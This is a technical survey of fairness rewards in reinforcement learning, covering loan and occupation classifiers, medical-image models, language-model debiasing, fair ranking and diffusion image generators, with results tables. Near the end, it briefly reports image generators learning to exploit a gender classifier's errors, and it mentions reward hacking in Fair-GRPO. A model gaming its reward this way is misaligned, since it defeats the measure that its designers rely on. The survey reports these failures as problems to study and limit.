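| Inverse probability | 1 / P(a and g) | 22.8 | 226.8 |

All four formulas give a male nurse about ten times the weight of a female nurse, but they weight professions differently. Inverse probability also gives more weight to rare professions, so each of the 136 female rappers has 477 times the weight of each of the 64,820 male professors. The equal opportunity formula keeps the average weight in every profession at 1.

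Despite its name, the equal opportunity formula doesn't reward a small equal opportunity gap. Take a profession with N people, and let TPR_w and TPR_m be the shares of its women and men whom the classifier labels correctly. The total reward from these people is

N × (TPR_w + TPR_m − 1)

The weights cancel the difference in group sizes, so both genders contribute equally to the reward. But the reward depends on the sum of the two genders' recognition rates, while the gap is the difference between them. A classifier that recognises 95% of female nurses and 65% of male nurses earns 0.60 per nurse, with a gap of 0.30. One that recognises 75% of each has no gap but earns only 0.50, so training would favour the first.

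Scaling still tends to narrow gaps because it removes the benefit of using gender to predict occupation. BiasBios has 0.88 female nurses for every female physician, but only 0.09 male nurses for every male physician. A classifier trained for accuracy alone therefore needs stronger evidence to label a man a nurse than to label a woman one. The equal opportunity weights change both ratios to 0.49, so the classifier needs equally strong evidence for men and women.

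The gap then closes if men's and women's biographies are equally easy to classify. Some of the gap remains if male nurses are harder to recognise, and it reverses if they are easier. The learner gets no signal to correct either outcome. In a profession with equal numbers of men and women, every equal opportunity weight is 1, so scaling the rewards has no effect, however large the gap is.

The designer can also calculate these weights before training and multiply an ordinary cross-entropy loss by them, so a scaled accuracy reward doesn't need RL. Eshuijs and colleagues trained a supervised classifier with the same weights for comparison.

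### What RL added on BiasBios

The experiment used a fixed language model, BERT, to turn each biography into a list of numbers. Eshuijs and colleagues then trained small classifiers on these numbers with supervised learning, PPO and DQN, as well as the linear method LinUCB. The table compares results without scaling to results with the equal opportunity weights. The gap is the root mean square of the 28 professions' equal opportunity gaps, in percentage points. Every profession counts equally towards F1.

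| Method | Accuracy (%), unscaled → scaled | Gap, unscaled → scaled | F1, scaled | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.0 → 80.1 | 16.4 → 7.1 | 71.7 | 1.0 |
| PPO | 79.7 → 79.2 | 14.4 → 8.5 | 66.0 | 2.9 |
| DQN | 80.1 → 79.2 | 13.7 → 10.1 | 66.4 | 57.4 |
| LinUCB | 78.4 → 74.6 | 15.5 → 12.2 | 59.8 | 31.9 |

Scaling narrowed the gap for every method, but supervised learning ended with the smallest gap and the highest accuracy, in the shortest time.

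PPO and DQN had a low F1 partly because they failed to recognise two rare professions. This failure also lowers their overall gap, because a classifier that misses a profession entirely has a true positive rate of zero for both genders, and so a gap of zero. The effect is small, since leaving out the two zeros would raise PPO's gap from 8.5 to about 8.8.

RL did nearly as well as supervised learning when Eshuijs and colleagues kept only the eight professions with plenty of data for both genders. Supervised learning reached 86.3% accuracy with a gap of 2.4, PPO 85.8% with 2.8, and DQN 86.2% with 2.2. Bandit feedback would lead us to expect this, because a learner that chooses among 28 labels and sees few rappers rarely guesses "rapper", and so rarely learns when that guess is right.

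PPO also needed more carefully chosen weights. Inverse probability weights reduced its accuracy to 45.8%, with a gap of 10.5. Supervised learning with the same weights kept 72.1% accuracy, with a gap of 6.1, the smallest of any method on the full dataset.

Without scaling, LinUCB generally did better on whichever gender was more common in a profession. For example, it recognised female nurses more often than male ones. Scaling overcorrected and reversed this pattern. Much of the gap measured after scaling favoured the minority gender, but the root mean square doesn't show this because it ignores the direction of a gap. Fixed weights keep favouring male nurses even after the two rates are equal, whereas a reward based on the gap would have stopped at that point.

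LinUCB did better on a two-label task, classifying tweets as happy or sad, with dialect standing in for race. Its accuracy was 75.3% and its gap 10.4, compared with 75.5% and 11.4 for supervised learning, but differences this small could be due to chance. Eshuijs and colleagues don't use non-differentiable fairness metrics in their own rewards, but they close by encouraging work on updates "based on non-differentiable fairness metrics".

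### Weights that respond to performance

EQPO, the version of GRPO that Dai and colleagues designed for medical diagnosis, recalculates its weights throughout training. It divides each GRPO advantage by

T = √N × r̄

where N is the number of samples from the patient's group and r̄ is the group's mean reward. A correct diagnosis earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so r̄ is the group's accuracy. EQPO also divides by the same factor for the whole dataset that the patient comes from, then rescales the advantages in the batch to a standard deviation of 1.

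Suppose group A has 400 patients and an accuracy of 0.8, and group B has 25 patients and an accuracy of 0.4. T is 16 for A and 2 for B, so an advantage in B counts eight times as much as an equal advantage in A.

Dai and colleagues give the example of two equally accurate groups, one 100 times as large as the other. GRPO gives every patient the same weight, so the minority contributes about 1% of the update (1/101). With EQPO, each minority patient counts √100 = 10 times as much as a majority patient, which raises the minority's share to about 9% (10/110).

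Dividing by N instead of √N would give each group half the update. Dai and colleagues tried this and report that it made training unstable. It reduced the equal opportunity gap further, from 5.49 to 4.65 points, but lowered F1 from 0.302 to 0.272.

EQPO gives a group more weight when its accuracy falls, so it is closer to a fairness reward than fixed weights are. But the formula doesn't compare the groups. In the 100:1 example, if the minority reached an accuracy of 0.9 while the majority was at 0.7, each minority patient would still count 7.8 times as much as each majority patient. The weights would be equal only if the minority were ten times as accurate as the majority.

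Nor can scaling help with patients whom the model always misdiagnoses, since their GRPO advantages are zero and dividing by T changes nothing.

### Results on medical images

Dai and colleagues trained three models on seven public datasets of X-rays, CT scans, mammograms, ultrasound and skin images, with groups based on age and sex. The table compares GRPO with EQPO. "Spread" is the standard deviation across groups, and the predictive parity gap is the largest difference between groups in the share of positive diagnoses that are wrong. Everything except F1 is in percentage points.

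| Measure, GRPO → EQPO | QoQ-Med3-8B | MedGemma-4B | Qwen-2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 spread | 0.0467 → 0.0262 | 0.0418 → 0.0383 | 0.0463 → 0.0229 |
| Accuracy spread | 4.76 → 4.53 | 4.17 → 4.08 | 4.68 → 4.41 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 10.38 → 5.49 | 6.48 → 6.66 | 9.09 → 5.55 |
| False positive rate gap | 8.47 → 5.24 | 4.82 → 5.33 | 4.61 → 4.39 |
| Predictive parity gap | 16.63 → 22.66 | 22.42 → 11.67 | 11.39 → 16.80 |
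| Accuracy | 76.62 → 78.66 | 80.02 → 81.83 | 80.45 → 80.75 |

The main reported result is a 43.9% drop in F1 spread on QoQ-Med3, but the drop on MedGemma was only 8%. EQPO did worse than GRPO on predictive parity for QoQ-Med3 and Qwen, and on equal opportunity and false positive rates for MedGemma.

Dai and colleagues offer a proof that EQPO leads to a smaller accuracy spread than GRPO. They assume that all groups start equally accurate and improve in proportion to their share of the update. In the experiments, the accuracy spread fell by only 2% to 6%.

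MedGemma's F1 improved for 25 of the 33 combinations of group and dataset, but it fell for some groups. On HAM10000, a set of skin images, F1 rose from 0.222 to 0.309 for patients aged 51 to 75, but fell from 0.383 to 0.302 for those aged 18 to 25 and from 0.262 to 0.186 for those aged 26 to 50. The difference between the best and worst age groups shrank, partly because diagnoses got worse for the group that had been doing best.

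When the age and sex of patients are missing, EQPO forms groups by difficulty instead. The model answers each prompt ten times, and a clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar lists of rewards. EQPO then gives more weight to small clusters with low rewards. These clusters match the real groups only loosely, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.109, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

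Without labels, EQPO still reduced the F1 spread on QoQ-Med3, to 0.0356. On MedGemma it raised the spread to 0.0547 and the equal opportunity gap to 11.56, although overall F1 improved by 12.5%. This 12.5% appears in the paper's abstract alongside a 27.2% narrower predictive parity gap, but the second figure comes from the version with labels. The version without labels had a wider predictive parity gap than any competing method.

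### Scoring each answer for bias

A bias score depends on the sampled answer, so it doesn't cancel out in a policy gradient. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained a small model to rate text from 0 (most biased) to 1 (least biased). Three commercial language models took turns picking the most and least biased sentence in sets of four. A ranking method turned their choices into scores for 2,930 sentences, and the small model learned to predict those scores. A sentence about a chess player's strategy scored 0.96, and one describing Arab people as violent scored 0.

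They then trained Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, on 20,999 prompts. GRPO and PPO used the bias scores as rewards, while DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) learned from pairs of better and worse answers written in advance.

| Test | Before training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
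| BBQ, correct answers | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| TruthfulQA, correct answers | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts measure how toxic the model's continuations of a text are. The BBQ questions used here invite a stereotyped guess, but the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. GRPO did best on all three bias tests without losing factual knowledge, as measured by TruthfulQA, but its BBQ score of 31.2% is slightly worse than random guessing, since the questions have three options.

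GRPO's lead over PPO may partly come from scoring four answers to each prompt, while PPO scored one. With two answers per prompt, GRPO got 27.8% on BBQ, below PPO's score, though its toxicity was still slightly lower than PPO's. With eight, it got 37.8% on BBQ.

The BBQ result also did not carry over to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. GRPO reduced that model's toxicity on BOLD from 0.0169 to 0.0125, but its BBQ result fell from 48.7% to 47.2%. DPO and PPO also did slightly worse on BBQ than the original model. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few prompts resembling BBQ.

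A bias score suits harms that a reader can find in a single text, such as insults and stereotypes, but it can miss unequal treatment completely. A language model that sent every woman a polite letter refusing her a loan could get a good score for each letter, because the unfairness is only visible when someone compares the decisions for women and men.

Scores for single answers can still help narrow a gap between groups. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) uses a trained model to score a language model's reasoning for fairness, and gives fairer reasoning more weight in the final decision. On a task involving comments about religion, this reduced the equalised odds gap by more than 10 points, from a starting value above 60. Across the tasks tested, the method made decisions fairer without reducing accuracy. It used the scores when making decisions, not as training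 rewards.

### Putting a gap in a language model's reward

Penalizing the gap between groups has no effect in GRPO if every answer to a prompt receives the same penalty. Suppose a man and a woman ask a model the same question about careers, and the designer subtracts the difference between the average scores of the answers each receives from every answer's reward. All the answers to a prompt then lose the same amount, so the penalty disappears when GRPO subtracts their mean reward. The designer would have to adjust each answer's reward according to that answer's own effect on the gap.

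*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) argues that standard reward models and GRPO don't enforce equal treatment of prompts that differ only in demographic details, and proposes training objectives that do. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead builds group fairness into the reward model's training.

In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) treat the male and female versions of a prompt as one group. They reward a small Llama model for keeping the information content of its answers stable across the versions, and report less variation in job and investment recommendations. However, they measure information content by entropy, which doesn't identify the advice itself, so a list of four well-paid jobs can have the same entropy as a list of four badly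 paid ones.

*REFINE-LM* (Qureshi, Es-Sebbani and colleagues, 2024) uses the negative of a gap as the reward. Its model reads a sentence about two people, such as John and Mary, and fills in which of them was a senator, although the text gives no clue. For each name, the method subtracts the probability when the sentence says "was never a senator" from the probability when it says "was a senator", averaging over both orders of the names. The gap is half the distance between the two results. Suppose John's probability is 0.6 for "was" and 0.4 for "was never", and Mary's is 0.3 and 0.5. The results are 0.2 for John and −0.2 for Mary, so the gap is 0.2 and the reward is −0.2.

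This reward is computed from the model's probabilities, so in ordinary REINFORCE it would cancel out, as the penalty in the cooperative bandit method did. The printed update avoids this by replacing the log-probability of a sampled answer with the log of the distance between one sentence's probabilities and those of others in the batch. Since the reward is never positive, the update shrinks these distances, especially for sentences with a large gap. It therefore pushes the model towards similar probabilities for every sentence, which may reduce the gap but isn't the same as rewarding a smaller gap.

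The measured bias fell for all six models and all four kinds of bias in the main results. BERT's gender bias, for example, fell from 0.234 to 0.024. But in one example from RoBERTa, the probabilities of the top five answers ranged from 0.005 to 0.445 before training and from 0.127 to 0.177 after, so the method seems to flatten probabilities in general. On a reading test, a Llama model's top answer was right 57% of the time both before and after training, but the share of questions with the right answer among its top five fell from 94% to 76%.

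*Foundation Models at Work* (Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer test of a non-differentiable gap. A language model rewrites a job advertisement, and a matching program lists the candidates whose profiles are most similar to the new text. The reward is higher when the gender and location mix of those candidates is closer to a target. (The printed formula lacks the necessary minus sign, but the reported scores are negative.) Changing a word either leaves the list unchanged or swaps candidates, so the reward changes in jumps. Each advertisement has its own list, so the designer doesn't have to divide one gap among many advertisements.

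The results were mixed. On advertisements from the website Hacker News, the score improved from −23.48 to −20.17, though rewriting without the fairness reward already brought it to −21.75. In a test with candidates from BiasBios, the score improved slightly, from −6.14 to −5.93, but women's average impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) fell from 0.70 to 0.55. On data from a real hiring platform, women's ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.67, but the score the method was meant to improve fell from −20.96 to −22.67.

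## How is fairness rewarded when the output is a ranking or an image?

When the output is a ranking or an image, most methods sample a few outputs, score them, and estimate the policy gradient with REINFORCE, because there are too many possible outputs to compute it exactly. A job site can list 10 candidates in about 3.6 million orders and 20 candidates in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and the number of possible images is larger still. A bank, by contrast, has only two possible decisions about an applicant, so a learner that knew both rewards could compute the gradient exactly.

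Randomness also helps with fairness itself. Every ranking puts someone last, and a portrait of one person can't represent every group, so it makes more sense to judge a policy by its outputs on average than by any single one.

### Exposure and merit

Employers look at the top of a list more than the bottom. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (Singh and Joachims, 2019) defines the position bias of a place in the ranking as the fraction of users who examine it. A candidate's **exposure** is the average position bias of the places where the policy might put them. In the paper's experiments, place j has a position bias proportional to 1/log₂(1 + j), so the tenth place gets 29% as much attention as the first.

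Their example has five men, each with a 0.89 probability of being relevant to the employer, and five women, each with a probability of 0.88. Sorting by relevance puts all the men above all the women. With the position bias above, the men's average exposure is 0.590 and the women's is 0.319, so a 1% difference in relevance becomes an 85% difference in exposure.

Singh and Joachims want exposure to be proportional to **merit**, a function of relevance that the designer chooses. In their experiments, merit is relevance itself. A random mixture of rankings can make exposure proportional to merit. If the site lists the men first 51% of the time and the women first 49% of the time, their average exposures are 0.457 and 0.452, a ratio that matches 0.89 to 0.88.

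The mixture's average discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is only 0.2% below that of sorting by relevance. DCG is a standard measure of a ranking's usefulness that sums (2^relevance − 1)/log₂(1 + position) over all candidates.

Exact proportionality isn't always possible. If one candidate had a relevance of 1 and nine had 0.01, the first would deserve 100 times the exposure of each of the others, but no place in the list gets that little attention. Singh and Joachims therefore penalise unfairness in one direction only. If group i has at least as much merit as group j, the disparity is

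D = max(0, exposureᵢ/meritᵢ − exposureⱼ/meritⱼ)

where exposure and merit are averages over the group. Sorting by relevance gives D = 0.663 − 0.363 = 0.30 in the example, and the mixture gives 0. For individual fairness, they apply the same formula to pairs of candidates and take the average.

The one-sided formula does not penalize some unfair rankings. If the site always listed the women first, the men would get much less exposure despite their slightly higher relevance, but D would be zero. Singh and Joachims rely on the usefulness term to prevent this, but it has little influence in the example because listing the women first reduces DCG by less than 0.5%.

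A learner can also always reduce the disparity to zero by ranking candidates at random, whatever their merits. Everyone then gets the same exposure, so a group with more merit gets less exposure per unit of merit, which the formula allows. This is much like a bank closing its gaps by refusing everybody.

### FAIR-PG-RANK

Singh and Joachims's algorithm, FAIR-PG-RANK, needs a policy that samples rankings and gives each one a differentiable probability. It uses the **Plackett–Luce** model, in which a scoring model gives each candidate a score h and the policy draws the first-placed candidate with probability proportional to eʰ. The policy then draws the second from the remaining candidates in the same way, and continues until everyone is ranked. If candidates A, B and C have eʰ equal to 4, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 × 1, or about 0.38.

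The algorithm maximises U − λD, averaged over searches, where U is the expected usefulness of the ranking. The gradient of U is the usual policy gradient:

∇U = E[Δ(r) ∇log π(r)]

Here r is a sampled ranking, π(r) is its probability, and Δ(r) is its DCG divided by the highest DCG possible for that search (NDCG). Singh and Joachims subtract the average NDCG for the search as a baseline. When the disparity is positive, its gradient has the same form:

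∇D = E[(exposureᵢ(r)/meritᵢ − exposureⱼ(r)/meritⱼ) ∇log π(r)]

When the disparity is zero, so is this gradient.

The exposures inside the brackets come from one sampled ranking, but the average over rankings determines whether there is a penalty. The mixture of men-first and women-first lists therefore receives no penalty, because it is fair on average even though each list favors one group. If the designer instead applied the max(0, …) to each sampled ranking, the mixture would receive an average penalty of 0.15, and training would push the policy away from it.

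Singh and Joachims first tested the method without a fairness term on Yahoo search data, with 19,944 training queries. The table gives NDCG for the top ten results and expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which rewards a ranking for putting a satisfying result early.

| Method | NDCG, top ten | ERR |
|---|---|---|
| RankSVM (linear) | 0.759 | 0.437 |
| Policy gradient, linear | 0.761 | 0.450 |
| Policy gradient, neural network | 0.771 | 0.454 |
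| Gradient-boosted decision trees | 0.790 | 0.462 |

The policy gradient did slightly better than RankSVM, which optimises a smooth stand-in for ranking quality, but worse than boosted trees.

One fairness test of FAIR-PG-RANK used artificial data in which relevance was the sum of two features, but the second feature was always recorded as zero for a minority group. As the fairness weight λ increased, FAIR-PG-RANK learned to rely on the first feature and to rank more randomly. A two-step method, which predicted relevance and then adjusted the rankings to be fair, became less fair as its fairness weight increased, because it based the adjustment on relevance predictions that used the faulty feature.

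On the Yahoo data, individual disparity eventually fell to zero as λ rose, but NDCG also fell. Random ranking would also produce zero disparity, so the useful comparison is each method's NDCG at a given disparity. On German Credit, FAIR-PG-RANK achieved a better tradeoff between NDCG and disparity than its two competitors, but that test relied on the dataset's unreliable record of sex.

### Learning from clicks

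FAIR-PG-RANK needs to know how relevant each item is, but most websites only know what people clicked. Clicks depend on position as well as relevance, so a group that the site has ranked low in the past will seem to have less merit than it does. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (Yadav, Du and Joachims, 2021) corrects for this with a method called FULTR, which divides each click by the probability that the user examined that position. If one user in five looks at a position, a click there counts as five.

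The corrected clicks give the right merit on average, but dividing by an estimated merit brings back a bias. Suppose a group's true merit is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The average of 1/0.5 and 1/1.5 is 1.33, not 1. FULTR avoids the division by cross-multiplying:

D = meritⱼ × exposureᵢ − meritᵢ × exposureⱼ

Here merit and exposure are group totals. FULTR averages D over all searches and penalises the square of that average, so it penalises unfairness in either direction. But opposite disparities can cancel out. A site that listed men first in searches for engineers and women first in searches for nurses could have an average disparity of zero.

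The gradient of the squared penalty contains the average disparity over the whole dataset, which would take a lot of computation to recalculate at every step, so Yadav and colleagues use a running average from recent steps instead. This average is slightly out of date but less noisy than an estimate from a single search.

The FULTR experiments used Microsoft search data and the German Credit dataset, with clicks simulated from the known labels. The groups were web pages with high and low quality scores, and loan applicants with different reasons for borrowing, so the tests provide little evidence about social groups. FULTR could bring the disparity close to zero on both datasets. With 120,000 clicks on the Microsoft data, it did almost as well as a policy trained on the true labels.

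When FAIR-PG-RANK treated the same clicks as true relevance, increasing λ made its rankings less useful and less fair. Correcting the clicks for position did not solve the problem, because FAIR-PG-RANK still divided by the estimated merit. The comparison somewhat favours FULTR, since Yadav and colleagues measured the average disparity over searches, while FAIR-PG-RANK reduces the disparity within each search.

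Accidental clicks bias the estimate of disparity, although they don't change which policy looks most useful. More data doesn't remove this bias. When users clicked on 10% of the irrelevant items they examined, FULTR could not reach zero disparity even with 120,000 clicks. It could reach zero after Yadav and colleagues estimated the rate of accidental clicks and subtracted their effect. A website can measure this rate by inserting a few items it knows are irrelevant.

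### A differentiable rival

Some ranking measures can be computed without sampling. DCG and exposure depend only on the probability that each item takes each position. For 100 items, a table of 10,000 probabilities is therefore enough to compute both, even though there are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders.

Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024), in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*, build on this in a method called SOFaiR. A neural network predicts each item's relevance, and a final layer finds the table that maximises

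(1 − λ) × expected DCG + λ × OWA(group exposures)

OWA, an ordered weighted average, gives the most weight to the group with the least exposure. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, listing the men first in the earlier example scores 0.7 × 0.319 + 0.3 × 0.590 = 0.40, while equal exposure scores 0.45.

The layer repeatedly sorts the items, each time adjusting the scores to help the groups that are behind. The table is the average of the resulting rankings, so the site can show one of them at random. The best table can change abruptly when a predicted relevance changes slightly, so Dinh and colleagues train the network with a surrogate loss. Their method avoids sampling noise but introduces an approximation.

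In tests on Yahoo and Microsoft data with lists of 20 to 100 items, a policy-gradient method produced useful rankings but reduced unfairness inconsistently, especially in long lists. SOFaiR reached much lower unfairness with competitive usefulness. On long lists, it was also over ten times faster than SPOFR, an earlier method that solves a large optimisation problem for every search.

This comparison defined fairness as equal exposure regardless of merit, which is closer to demographic parity than to the aim of FAIR-PG-RANK and FULTR. Dinh and colleagues call the policy-gradient baseline "FULTR" but cite the FAIR-PG-RANK paper for it. If they ran either method with its published disparity measure, they scored it on a target it wasn't trained to meet.

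SOFaiR is the better choice when the site has reliable relevance labels and wants equal exposure in every search. It requires usefulness and exposure to be linear in the position probabilities, which rules out measures such as ERR, where the value of a result depends on the results above it. A policy gradient can optimise such measures. Of the three methods, only FULTR is designed to learn from clicks.

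Dinh and colleagues argue that penalty methods such as FULTR are badly suited to more than two groups, because summing the groups' penalties can hide one badly treated group. Yadav and colleagues brought FULTR's summed disparity close to zero with seven groups, but only after increasing the number of clicks.

### Generating an image as a sequence of actions

Text-to-image models often depict a narrow range of people. For example, Stable Diffusion 2 tends to draw people with light skin when asked for a dentist or a judge. It is a **diffusion model**, which starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until an image appears.

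These steps fit naturally into reinforcement learning. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, a project led by Pinterest, describe them as follows:

- The state is the prompt, the current noisy image and the step number.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, which the model draws from a normal distribution.
- The reward is zero until the last step, when a program scores the finished image.

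The probability of a finished image is very hard to compute, since many sequences of steps could lead to it. But each step is drawn from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to compute, and REINFORCE can multiply the final reward by the sum of the steps' log-probability gradients. Pinterest's version takes 50 steps per image and updates the model on five of them, chosen at random. It also uses PPO's clipping, with a range of 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.2.

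### One reward for sixteen images

For each prompt, the model generates 16 images, and a classifier sorts them into four skin tones. All 16 receive the same reward, the negated distance between the shares of the four tones and a uniform distribution:

reward = −√(Σ (share of each tone − 1/4)²)

A set of 16 images receives the maximum reward of 0 when it has four images of each tone. The reward is −0.87 when all 16 have the same tone and −0.46 when they split 10, 4, 1 and 1. A model that chose tones uniformly at random would average about −0.2, because random choices rarely split 16 images evenly.

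This reward would cancel out in GRPO, since every image made from the same prompt receives the same reward. The Pinterest method instead normalises rewards over the whole training batch, which contains 128 prompts with 16 images each. If a prompt's images are more balanced than the batch average, they get a positive advantage.

The shared reward is still noisy, as it is for loan decisions. Some prompts also produce more balanced images than others whatever the model does, and the batch average doesn't correct for that. DDPO, an earlier method for training diffusion models with rewards, compared each reward with past rewards for the same prompt. The Pinterest team considered this impractical with millions of prompts.

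They tested the trained model on prompts unlike those used in training: portraits of people in 100 occupations, and 200 prompts from the HRS-Bench benchmark that describe people with random objects. The table shows the distance from a uniform distribution, so lower is better.

| Model | Occupations | HRS-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 (base model) | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.562 | 0.527 |
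| RAFT | 0.464 | 0.527 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.453 | 0.498 |

Reward-weighted training uses images from the original model and gives more weight to those with high rewards, but it did not help on occupations. RAFT repeatedly trains on the model's own best-scoring images. It did almost as well as reinforcement learning on occupations, but its images were oversaturated and less realistic. Reinforcement learning reduced the distance by 19% on occupations and 14% on HRS-Bench, but the images were still far from balanced.

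The fairness reward also made the images worse. A score that predicts human preferences fell from 0.273 to 0.093, averaged over several test sets. Training for human preferences alone raised the preference score to 0.783 but worsened the skin-tone distance from 0.567 to 0.659. A model trained on both rewards, plus one for drawing the requested objects, had a preference score of 0.701 and a distance of 0.499. So rewarding quality as well as fairness avoided most of the loss in quality.

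### Credit for each image

Two methods from 2026 reward images individually. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, count how many of the N images for a prompt fall into each category. An image in a category with Nₖ members earns about

log((N − Nₖ)/Nₖ)

minus the average of this quantity over the categories. If 12 of 16 images show men, each of those earns −1.10 and each image of a woman earns +1.10. Images for the same prompt now have different rewards, so the signal would survive even GRPO's comparison within a prompt.

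This method assigns credit to each decision, as with approvals in a batch of loans. When N is large, the reward is the derivative of an entropy that is highest when all the categories are equally common. Chen and colleagues call the method Fair-GRPO and report that it made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium considerably fairer by gender, age and race while keeping image quality high.

Fair-GRPO adds up separate rewards for gender, age and race, so the total doesn't measure balance across combinations of them. A set of eight young women and eight old men would be balanced by gender and across those two ages, even though it contains no old women or young men.

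*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) rewards coverage instead of balance. Its method, MultiMaxPO, scores a set of k images on whether it contains at least one clear example of each category. Each image's credit is how much the set's score would fall without it. If three of four images show white people and one shows a Black person, removing one of the three doesn't lower the score, so only the fourth image gets credit.

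If category d has probability q_d, the expected number of categories covered is

Σ (1 − (1 − q_d)ᵏ)

With k = 1, this sum is always 1 because every image belongs to exactly one category, so scoring images one at a time gives the learner nothing to improve. With larger sets, raising the probability of a rare category increases the sum most. For k = 5, the slope of the sum with respect to a category's probability is 4.8 when that probability is 0.01 and 0.008 when it is 0.8. Onoda and colleagues prove that the sum is highest when all categories are equally likely.

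The Fairness Score measures balance from 0, when all images are in one category, to 1, when the categories are equally common. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, MultiMaxPO raised the score by between 0.22 and 0.36. The gain was smaller on another image generator, FLUX.1-dev, at between 0.07 and 0.19. MultiMaxPO also did better than a GRPO baseline that, like Fair-GRPO, assigned credit by counting.

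However, the Fairness Score pools the images from all prompts, so a model that drew every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man could get a perfect gender score. Pinterest's measure would detect this because it compares images made from the same prompt.

### Differentiating through the image generator

Image classifiers output probabilities, which are differentiable, so a designer can also train the generator with ordinary gradients. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) generate a batch of images and find which ones to change so that the batch matches a target distribution with the least total change. Suppose a classifier gives four images probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 of showing a woman, and the target is half women. Changing the second image to show a woman requires the least change, so the loss pushes that image towards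 "woman" and keeps the others as they are.

The method draws many sets of target labels at random, matches each set to the images, and ignores images whose best label is too uncertain. Other loss terms keep the new images similar to the originals.

The gradient is difficult to propagate back through all the denoising steps. The exact gradient grows exponentially with the number of steps, and in one test the loss had not fallen after 1,000 updates. Shen, Du and colleagues obtained a usable gradient by ignoring the effect of each step on later ones. The differentiable method therefore depends on an approximation, as SOFaiR does. The policy gradient is noisier but doesn't require differentiating the sampling process or the classifier.

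Bias here is the average difference between the groups' shares of the images, measured on 50 occupations. The table shows Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after training.

| Trained to balance | Gender bias | Race bias | Bias across combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gender and race together | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

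Balancing race alone made the gender bias slightly worse, so it is safer to train on all the attributes of interest together.

These reductions look much larger than Pinterest's, but the tests were different. The 50 occupations were new to the model, while the prompts were worded as in training. On 40 prompts with other wording and styles, race bias fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. A split of 10, 4, 1 and 1, about as unbalanced as the Pinterest model's portraits, would score 0.31 on this measure. This comparison is rough because skin tone and race are different attributes, but it suggests that neither method has a large advantage on unfamiliar prompts.

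### Adjusting the guidance instead of the model

Another approach is to steer the model while it generates images, leaving the model itself unchanged. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, He, Xue and colleagues (2024) give each group a weight that pushes images away from that group. They treat everything between the weights and the resulting group shares as a black box, and search for the weights that make the shares equal.

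Their "reinforcement solver" samples sets of weights from a normal distribution, scores each set by how close the groups' shares are to uniform, and moves the centre of the distribution with a policy gradient. They found it slow and not very effective, and replaced it with a simple rule that raises a group's weight in proportion to how far its share exceeds the target. Men made up 74% of the original model's images, 48% after one adjustment, and 49% after two. Each figure comes from 100 images, so the difference between 48% and 49% is well within chance.

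This is weak evidence against policy gradients in general. There are only two weights for gender and six for skin type, and the right direction to move each one is obvious. The simple rule has these directions built in, while the solver has to learn them.

The printed policy gradient also mistakenly multiplies each reward by the gradient of the sampling density instead of the gradient of the log density. The update still points towards higher rewards on average, but it is roughly 25 times too small with two groups and 4,000 times too small with six. If the code has the same mistake and the step size doesn't make up for it, that alone would make the solver slow.

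*Debias Anything* (2026) also keeps the diffusion model frozen. It defines an attribute with pairs of text prompts, then guides the composition of a batch of images towards chosen proportions. It doesn't need images labelled by group, and the paper reports better quality and diversity than other methods at similar levels of fairness.

### The classifier and the target

Fairness rewards for image generators depend on a classifier that infers people's gender, race or skin tone from their appearance, so its errors affect the reward. Suppose the classifier labels 10% of women as men and makes no other errors. If it labels half the people in a model's images as women, about 56% of the people are actually women.

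Training can also teach the model to exploit the classifier's errors. When Shen, Du and colleagues trained the network that removes the noise, it became better at producing images that the classifier labeled as one gender but people saw as the other. They recommend training the part of the model that interprets the prompt instead, and they used separate classifiers for evaluation. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues suspect that gradient-based methods are more prone to such exploitation because they use the reward model's gradients directly. Reinforcement learning can also lead to reward hacking, which Chen and colleagues discuss for Fair-GRPO along with ways to limit it.

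Most of these methods aim for equal shares, but Shen, Du and colleagues note that absolute equality may not always be the ideal. They trained one model to draw 75% young people and 25% old people while also balancing gender and race, and 24.8% of the people it drew were old. The Pinterest reward could also be used with unequal targets if 1/4 were replaced with the desired shares.

What counts as equal shares depends on how the designer categorizes people. Shen, Du and colleagues group white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one of four categories, so together they should make up 25% of the images. Onoda and colleagues use five categories and separate white and Latino people, so those two groups alone should make up 40%, which is incompatible with the first target.

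## What changes when outcomes are hidden or decisions alter the population?

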